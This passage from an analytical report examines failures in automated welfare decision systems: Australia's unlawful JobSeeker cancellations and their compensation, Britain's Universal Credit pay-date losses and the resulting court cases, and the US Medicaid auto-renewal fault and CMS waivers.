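Services Australia's reviewers checked whether legislation supported individual decisions, but they shared the assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful, so they were unlikely to flag it. Another team investigated cases in which a customer had come to serious harm, but it looked for signs of poor administration, and there were none when a cancellation had followed the procedure.

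As in the rent allowance example, a larger sample would not have helped, because every cancellation after a third failure had the same defect. A reviewer could have found it in a single file by asking where the caseworker had considered the person's circumstances.

There was also little warning from outside. Job-seekers saw no change in April 2022, so they had no new reason to call or complain. Services Australia's letters said that the person had no reasonable excuse, but did not give detailed reasons. A recipient could hardly have worked out that a caseworker was also supposed to consider whether to cancel the payment at all.

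The Ombudsman's guide says agencies should test a system against the legislation itself, both throughout the system's life and whenever they modify it. Testing after each modification would have missed this fault, because the law had changed and the software hadn't, so agencies also need to test whenever the law changes.

A simple test of this amendment would have been to ask a caseworker to enter a decision for an invented job-seeker who had no reasonable excuse but whose payment should continue. The caseworker could not have done so, because the system offered no way to record the job-seeker's failure and keep the payment going.

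### Ten months from warning to pause

The warning came by chance, from outside lawyers who were advising DEWR on another matter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The lawyers warn that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary pauses cancellations under section 42AF(2), without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | DEWR receives the final advice |
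| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office |
| 4 December 2024 | The Secretary notifies the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee that the fault may have affected 964 people |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins writing to them |

DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal legal advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But he found that by March 2024 it knew enough to stop them, and that by continuing it had left job-seekers to bear the consequences if the lawyers were right.

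The dates support him. DEWR eventually paused the cancellations two months before it received the final advice, so it did not need that advice to act. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, at about 36 a month, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' warning and more than 100 after the draft advice.

Parliament had created the penalty, so DEWR could reasonably hesitate to switch it off. But if the cancellations were unlawful, each further month left more people with nothing to live on for four weeks, whereas pausing lawful cancellations would have let some people keep money they should have lost. HMRC, by comparison, took two weeks to pause its Child Benefit enquiries.

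DEWR could also have used a stopgap that needed no new code. Payments were unaffected until a caseworker recorded a failure, so DEWR could have had caseworkers consider each person's circumstances first. To spare someone, caseworkers would have had to leave a real failure off the record, making the record inaccurate. For a few months, that would still have been better than cancelling everyone's payments.

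### The 964 people, and 45 more

Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the system made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. JobSeeker Payment, the main unemployment benefit, is already below the poverty line, and these people lost all of it for at least four weeks.

First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only about 16% of people using providers, according to the Ombudsman. This difference must come from who reached a third recorded failure, and therefore partly from earlier decisions about demerits, capability and excuses, because the system automatically cancelled every payment after that point. At least 24% of the people affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading, which a caseworker using the new discretion might have taken into account.

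The system automatically cancelled the payments of another 45 people after the Secretary decided to pause cancellations. Their cases came under section 42AM, which applies to people who are told to get back in touch and don't do so within four weeks. DEWR paused cancellations under that section on 24 September 2024.

In late 2025 DEWR was still holding back cancellations manually. A manual pause is a workaround, and the agency has to check it as carefully as the original process. The urgent actions in DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* (2025) include better checks that the pauses were working.

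Letters and guidance also lagged. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure could end their payment. DEWR did not publish revised guidelines for providers until June.

### Other faults and the Deloitte review

In April 2020, well before the lawyers' warning, DEWR's IT staff found that the system was keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long. A second fault later had the same effect, and together the two faults affected 1,165 people. DEWR fixed both in August and September 2023, more than three years after finding the first.

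The repairs then caused a third fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. In May 2024 staff found a fourth, which since 2018 had put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before their capability assessments were complete. A fifth fault, found that September, gave people two days too few to get back in touch before the system cancelled their payments.

In these cases the software failed to do what DEWR wanted, so ordinary testing had a chance of exposing the fault. Testing was less likely to expose the fault involving the 2022 amendment, because the software did exactly what DEWR wanted.

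DEWR paused more penalties in March 2025. ACOSS (2025), the national council of welfare organisations, said the newly identified failures had affected over 10,000 people.

Meanwhile, the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system for DEWR from December 2024 to June 2025. It found the system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The software's logic did not match the policy or the law, and years of changes had harmed job-seekers in ways nobody had anticipated.

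Deloitte's review examined whether staff could trace the rules in DEWR's own software back to law and policy, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). It did not examine Services Australia's systems or the decisions people made. Cancellations depended on these as well, so even a review that found no problems would not have shown that cancellations were lawful.

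Deloitte also had to correct footnotes and references in its report, which is embarrassing for a review about traceability. But the main finding doesn't rest on Deloitte alone, because the Ombudsman independently found software that did not match the law. In an internal briefing, DEWR complained of factual errors and omissions in a draft of the Ombudsman's first report, but acknowledged that the draft shared several themes with Deloitte's report.

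### Unreliable reports from providers

The Ombudsman's second report, published in December 2025, examined how people had reached the Penalty Zone. All 964 had a provider when they lost their payments.

Services Australia often disagreed with providers' decisions when it reviewed them. Between April 2022 and July 2024 it investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone, and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job-seeker. The most common reasons were medical problems and confusion about what the person had to do or when. In capability assessments from July to September 2024, it found that 51% of the job-seekers assessed could not meet the requirements in their plans.

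In 60% of the cases where Services Australia found someone unable to meet the requirements, the main reason was information the person had only just disclosed. The outcome depended heavily on how well someone could explain personal problems to a stranger. The provider may never have heard the new information, so a high reversal rate doesn't prove that providers were careless. But the Ombudsman also found that providers' notes were thin and that people might not know whether a provider had written down what they said.

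DEWR's own reviews are stronger evidence of problems. At different stages, the department removed between 17% and 19% of the failures it checked. In early 2024, it found that in 54% of the capability interviews it reviewed, providers had not followed the correct procedure for updating a person's requirements.

DEWR nevertheless took little formal action against providers. From July 2022 to July 2024 it issued 11 warning notices and put one provider on a performance improvement plan, although it recovered A$7.07 million. If DEWR had too little data about a provider, it gave the provider a "moderate" rating, which meant that the provider was meeting expectations. DEWR first told the Ombudsman that it had an application to flag suspicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in demerits, but later said the application wasn't finished.

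These figures also show that caseworkers did not simply approve providers' reports, since they rejected more than a quarter of the failures they investigated. They used the discretion that the old procedure gave them, but nobody had told them that it had widened in April 2022.

In the Penalty Zone, though, caseworkers reviewed a person's excuse only after the payment had stopped, because the system suspended it as soon as a provider reported a failure. People in the other zones had five business days to respond first. Many people in the Penalty Zone who had a good excuse therefore lost their income while they waited for a caseworker to accept it. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone the five days.

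### Who deserved compensation

DEWR reviewed the cases of all 964 people and offered compensation only where it thought a caseworker using the discretion properly would have kept the payment going. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445.

The test follows the same logic as the £1 awards in *Lumba*, the British detention case, and that logic is somewhat persuasive. But DEWR had to judge what a caseworker would have decided up to three years earlier, and it often lacked the facts because no caseworker had considered whether cancellation was appropriate.

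The Ombudsman found the approach unfair. People DEWR turned down had to find old evidence to make up for the department's mistake. Anyone who had lost more than the benefit, for example by borrowing money or paying late fees, had to make a separate claim. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation or the reason for it.

The results also undermine the belief that the amendment changed nothing in practice. DEWR itself concluded that about two-thirds of these people should have kept their payments. Its reviewers may have given some of them the benefit of the doubt, but an amendment that only confirmed existing practice would not have changed so many outcomes.

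The government has since funded a broader compensation scheme. DEWR began sending invitations in batches in October 2026, using its records to find the people most likely to qualify. According to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*, people can claim for financial and non-financial losses, with or without an invitation. All of them have to submit a claim, unlike most of the carers in the DWP's reassessment.

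### What has restarted

On 26 October 2026 two parts of the framework came back into force, but not the cancellations that the Ombudsman had found unlawful.

| Penalty | Paused | Position after 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation after a third failure in the Penalty Zone, section 42AF(2) | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
| Cancellation for not getting back in touch within four weeks, section 42AM | 24 September 2024 | Resumed |
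| Cancellation for leaving a job or losing it through misconduct | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Suspension for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Resumed |
| Cancellation for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Still paused |

Before the restart, DEWR wiped all recorded failures and lifted every active suspension. Someone who misses an appointment now has five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage. If she does neither, her payment stops. If she still hasn't complied four weeks after the notice telling her what to do, the system may cancel the payment.

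DEWR corrected how the software calculates the four weeks and rewrote the notices. Providers' staff must complete training before they can use the penalty functions, and must declare that they are satisfied someone refused work before suspending that person's payment for refusing. DEWR also set up a team to check the framework continuously, and agreed a protocol with Services Australia on who does what when legislation changes. Of these changes, the protocol most directly addresses the 2021 failure, provided it makes someone responsible for comparing the new law with the code.

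The government has yet to make the harder repair, which is to put people into key parts of the decision process and make sure that they use discretion where the law requires it. It funded a programme to do this in its December 2025 budget update. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), Simon Duggan, now DEWR's Secretary, expected the remaining penalties to resume in the first quarter of 2027. He said that they would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.

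Extra staff will not be enough if the software still treats recording a failure as a decision to cancel. The two steps have to be separate, and caseworkers need time and information to decide whether to cancel. Polish job centres also had staff in the process, but they seldom corrected the software.

### What critics still dispute

Five organisations on DEWR's advisory group for the framework opposed the restart. Their joint statement, the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), argues that DEWR has not shown how its new process prevents unlawful decisions. (Centrelink is the Services Australia programme that pays benefits.) The groups want to abolish the framework and all compulsory activities, so better software would not satisfy them, but several of their objections still matter to people who accept penalties in principle.

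The largest disagreement is about past cancellations under section 42AM. The groups count more than 80,000 in a single year, while the Ombudsman's reports centre on 964 people. Economic Justice Australia, one of the five groups, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman has acknowledged concerns about these cancellations but has not made a finding on them or endorsed that estimate.

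DEWR replied in October 2025 that it used to contact people up to four times before cancelling their payments, and that a large majority of those who did not respond reported having a job three months later. Many had probably stopped needing the benefit, which affects how much harm the cancellations did but doesn't settle whether they were lawful. Even if nine out of ten had found work, cancelling 80,000 payments a year would have cut off 8,000 people who had not.

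The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) objects that the system can again cancel payments without human oversight. DEWR's published list of improvements includes the declaration by providers' staff before a work-refusal suspension, but no similar step before a section 42AM cancellation. The funding for human decision-makers is tied to discretion "where required by law", so whether such a step is necessary depends on what section 42AM requires. DEWR misjudged that kind of question in 2021, so its legal reasoning on this provision is worth publishing.

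The groups also report that people routinely wait more than three hours on DEWR's customer service line. Long waits make a five-day deadline much harder to meet, especially for someone with little phone credit or unstable housing. The groups complain that suspensions continued throughout the pauses. In August 2025, ACOSS said suspensions affected hundreds of thousands of people each quarter.

The Digital Protections Framework still had no legal force when the cancellations resumed. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was considering the responses, more than four years after parliament had told DEWR's Secretary to issue a framework.

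## Britain's Universal Credit: a pay-date problem and a new regulation

The software for Britain's Universal Credit applied the regulations correctly, unlike the Australian software, which kept applying a law that parliament had changed. But under those regulations, people who earned the same wage every month lost benefit because their payday sometimes fell on a weekend, a result that the Court of Appeal called irrational. Four single mothers went to court in 2018, and the DWP had no rule for correcting the problem until November 2020.

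### How the software calculates an award

The DWP works out Universal Credit separately for each monthly assessment period, which normally starts on the day of the month when the person first claimed. Someone who claimed on 15 March has periods that run from the 15th to the 14th. The money arrives within a week after the period ends.

Employers report wages to HMRC, which passes the figures to the DWP. The software counts whatever wages appear in the period and adjusts the award without a caseworker's decision. The Welfare Reform Act 2012 would have allowed the DWP to average earnings, as it can for carers, but ministers chose to count actual receipts.

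For someone who earns more than the work allowance, the calculation is

award = maximum amount − taper rate × (earnings − work allowance)

The maximum amount depends on the household's needs, such as rent and children. The work allowance is what a claimant can earn before the benefit starts to fall, and only people with children or a limited ability to work get one. The taper rate is the share of further earnings that the DWP deducts from the benefit. In 2020 the rate was 63%, and the monthly allowance was £292 for claimants who got help with housing costs and £512 for those who did not, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020).

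### Two wages in May, none in June

Suppose a single mother takes home £800 a month and her maximum Universal Credit amount is £1,000, including housing costs. In a normal month she gets £1,000 − 63% × (£800 − £292) = £679.96.

Her employer pays her on the last day of the month, and her assessment periods also begin on that day. Because 31 May 2020 was a Sunday, her employer paid her on Friday 29 May.

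| Assessment period | Paydays | Earnings counted | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April to 30 May | 30 April and 29 May | £1,600 | £175.96 |
| 31 May to 29 June | None | £0 | £1,000.00 |
| Both periods | | £1,600 | £1,175.96 |
| Two normal periods | | £1,600 | £1,359.92 |

She has lost £183.96, which is 63% of £292. The software deducted one work allowance from two wages in the first period, and in the second there was no wage to deduct one from. Her wage makes no difference to the loss. As long as the award stays above zero, each occurrence costs

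taper rate × work allowance

A claimant with the £512 allowance lost £322.56. In 2018, someone with the same payday and assessment periods would have had four periods without a wage. At 2020 rates, those four periods would have cost the claimant £735.84, or £1,290.24 with the £512 allowance.

The swings also harmed claimants. The mother in the example has to live in June on her May wage and £175.96 of benefit. Erin Barrett, a real claimant, received as little as £55 in some months and more than £900 in others, and fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. Another, Claire Woods, gave up plans to work for the National Health Service because it paid staff on the last working day of the month. Her sister, whose assessment periods began on the 15th, did not have this problem.

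Claimants without a work allowance saw their awards fluctuate but lost nothing overall. Some people gained. If the mother took home £1,300 a month, two wages in one period would reduce her award to zero, but she would receive the full £1,000 in the next, which is £270.08 more than two normal awards combined.

### Why the DWP refused an exception

Claimants noticed the problem from their own payments, but neither they nor caseworkers could fix it. Caseworkers could correct wage reports that were wrong or late, but these reports were accurate. Closing the claim and starting again did not help, because a claimant kept the same assessment periods unless she stayed off the benefit for more than six months. The DWP suggested that claimants ask their employers to change the payday, but two of the women had already asked and been refused.

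In court, the DWP accepted that the effect was arbitrary but gave three reasons for keeping the rule. It said assessment periods were never meant to match calendar months or paydays. It argued that a system for millions of people needs simple rules, which will always produce some hard cases, and that an exception would undermine automation.

The third argument included figures. The DWP had spent £1.3 billion on the computer system and expected to spend another £1 billion. One official said that software able to change assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the minimum cost of a fix at about £7.35 million. Correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half, and the correction would last only until the claimant changed jobs or paydays.

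The amount of manual work depended on how many people were affected, which nobody knew. The court heard that it might be 85,000, in which case making one correction for each person would take 127,500 hours. Three days after the judgment, the minister Will Quince told the House of Commons that the number was more like 1,500, according to the debate in Streetguide's *Universal Credit* (2020). That would reduce the work to 2,250 hours. He based his figure partly on the roughly 1,000 people who had disputed their earnings, which was probably a poor guide because the DWP had until then insisted that its calculation was lawful.

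The DWP had already made one workaround, for the benefit cap. The cap limits a household's total benefits and applies to some people with low or no earnings, so a month without a wage could make a working claimant subject to it. When advisers raised such cases, the DWP found a way to lift the cap for those months, though a solicitor for the claimants did not know how it had done so.

### Why the court found the refusal irrational

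A lower court had ruled for the women in January 2019. The regulations required the DWP to base earned income on the amounts a person received in a period, and the judges thought this left room to move a wage to the month it belonged to. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in June 2020. The lower court's reading might have required the DWP to examine every sales bonus or builder's advance to decide which month it was for, but the regulations were meant to let a computer do the calculation.

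The women still won, on the ground of irrationality. English courts can overturn a government decision that falls outside the range of reasonable decisions, but this test is very hard to meet, especially in social policy. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the leading judgment, weighed the harm of leaving the problem alone against the cost of fixing it.

The harm was severe and recurring, and it depended on the date of the claim. Jobcentre staff had not warned the women that this date mattered. The harm also undermined the benefit's main purpose of encouraging work, because several of the women said their finances would have been steadier without a job. Ministers had chosen monthly periods largely because most people are paid monthly.

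Rose did not accept that the cost was prohibitive. The regulations already contained many exceptions, and the DWP had repeatedly changed the software to fit them. Weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, and she thought a program could identify a claimant whose payday fell at the end of her assessment period, detect two roughly equal wage payments, and move the second to the next period. Ministers had also never considered this problem and decided to accept it. Papers from 2012 showed that officials had told a minister that the computer might be able to flag unusual jumps in income.

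This part of the ruling carried some risk because judges are poorly placed to estimate the cost of software. But most of the changes the DWP had costed, such as altering everyone's assessment periods, were much larger than the one the women needed, and the department's later experience supports Rose on this point.

### What the new regulation permits

The court left the DWP to choose a solution. The *Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* came into force on 16 November, less than five months after the judgment. If an employer pays someone "on a regular monthly basis" and reports more than one payment in an assessment period, the DWP may count one of them in a different period. In the example, it could move the wage of 29 May to the period that began on 31 May, and the mother would get £679.96 twice.

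The power is wider than the judgment required. It covers two monthly wages in one period whatever the reason, and the DWP can move a wage forwards or back. It can also remove the gains that some higher earners used to make. Like the Australian amendment, the regulation uses the word "may", so the DWP does not have to correct every case.

In its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), the DWP said it expected no significant impact on the public sector, which is hard to reconcile with the costs it had described in court. The department also said that the issue affected less than 1% of working claimants and that it had no plans for a formal review.

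The new rule applies only to assessment periods that began on or after 16 November 2020, so it did not correct earlier losses. Some people recovered the money through appeals. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the judge set aside four decisions about one claimant's awards in 2020, including two decisions made before the Court of Appeal's ruling. The judge told the DWP to remake all four lawfully. People who did not know they had lost money were unlikely to appeal.

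### From manual disputes to automatic corrections

At first the DWP corrected awards by hand and relied largely on claimants to report the problem. The Social Security Advisory Committee, which examines draft benefit regulations, worried that many people would miss out. The committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020) and the attached letters show that it asked the DWP to publish, at least twice a year, how many people should have had a correction and what percentage of them got one. Quince replied that the DWP did not have the data.

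The DWP later announced that software would find the cases. Pete at CAB, a Citizens Advice adviser in Cornwall, wrote in the forum thread *Two payments in one assessment period* that he understood that the software only flagged the wages and that somebody still had to contact the claimant and open a dispute.

The process has since become more automatic. In November 2025 the DWP said that software usually identified double wages and corrected the award, while a central team handled the few it missed, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. Sir Stephen Timms, who pressed Quince for a fix in 2020 as chair of the Work and Pensions Committee, is now the minister responsible. On 6 November 2026 he again said the correction was automated "in most cases", in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026). He gave no figures, so the number of people the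 software misses is still unclear. Someone it misses may see only an unusually low payment, followed by a high one that seems to make up for it.

The new regulation came 31 months after the first court claims in April 2018. A temporary waiver, like those American Medicaid agencies used, can be much quicker. But the court case led to a permanent rule for everyone in the same position, whereas carers who won at the First-tier Tribunal changed only their own debts.

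### Paid every four weeks

Sharon Pantellerisco's case shows how narrow that rule is. She worked 16 hours a week as a paid carer for her grandmother, at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour, and her employer paid her every four weeks. The benefit cap limited her benefits to £1,666.67 a month unless her earnings in an assessment period reached the equivalent of 16 hours a week at the minimum wage.

She worked exactly those hours, but the DWP compared four weeks' pay with a threshold for a whole month:

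- threshold: 16 × £8.21 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23
- four weeks' pay: 16 × £8.21 × 4 = £525.44

She was £43.79 short in 11 periods out of 12, and each time the cap cost her about £490, or roughly £5,400 over the year. Working about 80 minutes more a week would have exempted her from the cap, but her grandmother's care plan fixed the hours at 16.

In July 2020 a High Court judge applied the reasoning in *Johnson* and ruled in Pantellerisco's favour. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, called the similarity between the cases "superficial". The women in *Johnson* were paid monthly, the pattern the system was designed for, but bank closures occasionally moved a wage into the wrong month. Correcting this was "fine-tuning". Pantellerisco's pay cycle did not match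 the assessment period at all, and helping her would have meant changing a basic principle of the benefit.

Her barrister suggested going back to an earlier benefit's test, which was based on hours worked, but ministers had deliberately replaced it with one based on earnings. The other option was to count pay she had earned but not yet received. The DWP said this would be difficult for people with changing wages or several jobs, and Underhill thought the risk to the system was real enough that ministers could reasonably refuse.

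### Where the line lies

Neither the size of Pantellerisco's loss nor the regularity of her pay explains the different results. She lost far more than a claimant in the *Johnson* group would have in a year like 2018. Underhill also relied on parliament's approval of the regulations, but parliament had approved those challenged in *Johnson* too.

The two cases differ in whether the correction fits the system's existing principle. In *Johnson*, the DWP only had to move a wage to the month in which it would normally have arrived. In *Pantellerisco*, it would have had to treat money as income before the claimant received it, or stop using income as the test. This is a reasonable limit on what judges should redesign, but it makes less sense as a measure of fairness. The threshold is based on a 16-hour week, and steady four-weekly pay can be converted to a monthly amount in one step (£525.44 ×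 13 ÷ 12 = £569.23), which gives exactly the threshold.

The evidence probably mattered too. In *Johnson* the court could describe a specific fix that a program could carry out, and it rejected the DWP's detailed objections. In *Pantellerisco* the DWP only outlined its objections, but the claimant had not proposed a worked-out alternative to test them against. The court might have found it harder to dismiss a simple conversion for people with one job and steady pay.

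Underhill said it was "very much to be hoped" that the DWP would find a solution. Five years later, in April 2026, Timms confirmed that the DWP still moved wages only for people paid by the calendar month, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026). When the advisory committee asked in 2020 why the new regulation left out people on four-weekly pay, officials replied that these workers did not lose a work allowance. That is true, because they receive at least one wage in every period, but it does not address the problem with the benefit cap.

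The monthly threshold has been £881 since April 2026, according to the Royal College of Nursing, so someone in Pantellerisco's position would now fall about £68 short. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Listen and learn*, a proper fix for people whose pay follows a weekly pattern would require restructuring the system to let claimants choose between monthly and four-weekly assessment. The court was unwilling to impose such a change. The government says it is reviewing the design of Universal Credit. Full Fact's *Is the government on track with its review of Universal Credit?* (2026) reports that ministers said in 2025 that the review had no terms of reference, and that in September 2026 the DWP would not say when the review would finish.

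## US Medicaid renewals: a shared software error and temporary waivers

In August 2023, American officials found that software in many states was ending the health insurance of children who still qualified. About two weeks later they ordered every state to check its system, and by late September they had announced that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. They acted much faster than Britain's DWP, which corrected a known flaw in Universal Credit only after four claimants had taken it to the Court of Appeal.

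Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes. States run it under federal rules and share the cost with the federal government. A smaller programme, the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), covers children in families that earn slightly too much for Medicaid. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees both, but each state has its own eligibility system.

### How automatic renewal works

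States have to check regularly that people still qualify. Federal regulations require them to try an automatic or "ex parte" renewal first, which means using existing data before asking the person for anything. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to state Medicaid directors, sets out the process:

1. The state looks at reliable information it already has or can obtain, such as wage records.
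2. If this shows that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage and sends a notice. The person has to respond only if something in the notice is wrong.
3. If the information is insufficient, the state sends a partly completed form that asks only for what is missing. Most people have at least 30 days to return it.
4. If no form comes back, the state ends the coverage after at least 10 days' notice.

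The last step is a procedural termination, in which the state ends coverage because it lacks the paperwork, without having found the person ineligible. Someone who returns the form within 90 days can have the decision reconsidered without a new application.

A state may process a family's renewals together, but it must decide each person's eligibility separately. The faulty systems instead made one decision for the whole household.

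### A family of four

A hypothetical family of two parents and two children had an income of $45,000 in 2023, which was 150% of that year's federal poverty level of $30,000 for four people. Their state covered adults up to 133% of the poverty level and children up to 210%, the same limits as in one of CMS's examples.

| | Income limit | Correct process | Faulty process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each parent | $39,900 | State sends a form | State sends a form |
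| Each child | $63,000 | State renews coverage automatically | State requires the same form |
| If nobody returns the form | | Parents lose coverage | All four lose coverage |

The parents know they earn too much, so they have little reason to return the form. They may not realise that their children's insurance depends on it.

The family could still have been on Medicaid because of a pandemic rule. From 2020 until spring 2023, states kept almost everyone enrolled in return for extra federal money, even people whose incomes had risen. States then had to recheck everyone's eligibility, a process called the "unwinding".

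Children were especially at risk because their income limits are higher. The median state limit for children was 255% of the poverty level, compared with 133% or less for adults in most states. But the fault could also affect families in which everyone was within the limits. In another of CMS's examples, a couple and their daughter have an income at 90% of the poverty level, but the state needs more information about the father. Under the faulty process, the mother and daughter would lose their insurance if he did not reply.

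### How CMS found the fault

A CMS investigation of several states uncovered the fault, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). The centre had long feared that many children were losing coverage by mistake. Some of the faulty code may have been in place for years without doing much damage, because states ended hardly anyone's coverage during the pandemic.

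NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, responded that the issue had "not emerged previously". CMS maintained that the requirement was longstanding. The wording of the regulation supports CMS, since states must renew coverage under it "without requiring information from the individual if able to do so". But if the rule was that clear, CMS should have caught the problem earlier through its oversight.

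In its letter of 30 August, CMS gave every state until 13 September to test its system and report back. States with the fault had to stop the affected procedural terminations immediately and restore people's coverage from the day it had ended. They also had to tell people how to have medical bills from their time without coverage paid. If a state could not quickly work out which members of a household it had wrongly removed, it had to reinstate all of them.

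Repairing the software would take longer, so CMS offered several ways to protect people in the meantime:

- Staff could check each household that had not returned its form and renew the eligible members by hand.
- The state could suspend renewals for all households with more than one person.
- It could extend the coverage of affected people for up to 12 months.
- It could propose another method for CMS to approve.

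Manual checks kept renewals moving but needed a lot of staff. A suspension needed fewer staff but created a backlog. Extending coverage was simple but would keep some people enrolled who no longer qualified. All three options put the risk of a mistake on the government while it fixed the system, whereas HMRC had put that risk on families by suspending Child Benefit before checking their payroll records.

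CMS could not change the states' code, but it could withhold the extra pandemic funding, demand a corrective plan and fine a state that did not follow it. It also offered to pay 90% of the cost of approved repairs.

### Thirty states and half a million people

On 21 September the federal government announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage and that 30 states had reported the fault (American Hospital Association, 2023). The count of 30 includes the District of Columbia (KFF Health News, *Medicaid To Be Reinstated For Nearly 500,000 People Mistakenly Removed*, 2023).

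The half a million people included adults as well as children, although some headlines suggested otherwise. The figure was early, because states had only two weeks to investigate and could submit preliminary findings. It may include some parents who no longer qualified, because states that could not identify the right people had to reinstate whole households. It does not measure how many people would have lost coverage later if CMS had not intervened.

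### Why separate systems made the same mistake

CMS (2023) said it believed several states had programmed their systems incorrectly. The reason so many made the same error is less clear.

The error probably arose partly because much of Medicaid does work by household. Families often apply together, the state counts their income together, and it may send them a single form and notice. A programmer could easily record one result for the whole case, "renewed" or "form needed", and miss the step where the law requires a result for each person.

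Contractors can also spread mistakes between states. Many states pay private companies to build and maintain their eligibility systems, and the same company may work for several of them. Conduent, for example, helps several states run their Medicaid systems, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). A company that misreads a federal rule in one state can repeat the mistake in another. This is a plausible explanation for the 2023 fault, but CMS's letter did not trace the fault to any company.

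Contractors affect the speed of repairs too. State officials usually can't edit the code themselves, so they submit a change request, a written order that the contractor prices, schedules, programs and tests. Even an urgent correction may have to wait behind other changes. Federal money makes the work cheaper for the state but doesn't increase the number of programmers available, which is one reason CMS required temporary protections as well as a repair. States with separate versions of the software must also each order and test their own correction.

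A shared fault is harder to discover than the number of agencies suggests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30 states each have a 10% chance of noticing a fault in a given year. If they look for it independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If they all rely on tests by the same three contractors, and each contractor has a 10% chance, it is only

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

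Comparing results between states doesn't help much either, because a state with the fault looks normal beside others that have it. Ordinary file checks could easily miss the fault too. The record would show that the state sent a form and nobody returned it, which looks like a valid reason to end coverage.

When systems share a fault, one discovery can lead to corrections in all of them, provided somebody is responsible for passing it on. CMS did this well, and its letter included worked examples of families that states could use as test cases. Running a parent and child with different income limits through the software before the unwinding would have exposed the fault in minutes. Australia's employment department could have found its unlawful cancellations with a similar test.

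### What the temporary waivers allowed

CMS expected trouble with renewals well before it found the household fault. In March 2022 it invited states to apply for waivers under section 1902(e)(14)(A) of the Social Security Act, which lets it temporarily set aside some eligibility rules to protect people from wrongly losing coverage. It granted more than 400 waivers to 52 states and territories from April 2022 to November 2024, according to CMS's *Use of Unwinding-Related Strategies to Support Long-Term Improvements* (2024).

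Fifty of them used waivers to renew more people automatically. For instance, a state might have verified a year earlier that a woman had no income. At renewal, its software searches the wage databases and finds nothing. The state might normally have to send her a form, because an empty search result doesn't prove that she still has no income. A waiver let it rely on the earlier finding and renew her coverage.

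Other waivers let states accept new addresses from sources such as health plans and the postal service, or help people complete their forms. Twenty states used waivers to reinstate eligible people after procedural terminations.

CMS repeatedly extended these waivers, which were meant to be temporary. In December 2023 it moved the end date to 31 December 2024, and CMS's *Extension of Temporary Unwinding Related Flexibilities* (2024) announced a further extension to 30 June 2025. By then some had been available for more than three years.

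In November 2024 CMS decided whether each type of waiver could continue. More than half could, in some form, but on different legal bases.

| Temporary measure | CMS's decision in 2024 | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Taking new addresses from the postal service and health plans | Compulsory by December 2025 | Federal regulation of April 2024 |
| Not making people apply for other benefits first | Compulsory by June 2025 | Federal regulation of April 2024 |
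| Using the income figure from SNAP, the food assistance programme | Optional | State's verification plan |
| Renewing people with very low verified income when databases return nothing | Optional | State's verification plan |
| Ignoring growth in some people's assets after they apply | Optional | State plan |
| Renewing children for 12 months based on their last decision | Ended in June 2025 | New waiver needed |
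| Not recording telephone signatures | Ended in June 2025 | New waiver needed |

A state plan is a state's formal agreement with CMS about how it will run Medicaid, and a verification plan lists the data the state uses to check eligibility.

The optional measures are now permanent policy, but CMS first granted them as departures from the rules. It later concluded that states could achieve much the same result under existing rules. For example, to renew someone when the databases return nothing, a state must have previously verified that the person's income was no higher than the poverty level, searched all its usual sources and confirmed that the person still lives in the state. CMS considers a verification from the last three years reasonable. These details come from guidance, which is informal policy, so a later administration could withdraw them more easily than a regulation.

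Even regulations aren't entirely secure. Congress's 2025 tax and spending law barred CMS from enforcing parts of the April 2024 regulation until late 2034.

States can still ask for new waivers, but CMS now considers each request individually and sets a time limit. CMS also gave states until 31 December 2026 to comply fully with the renewal requirements, more than three years after it told them to fix the household fault.

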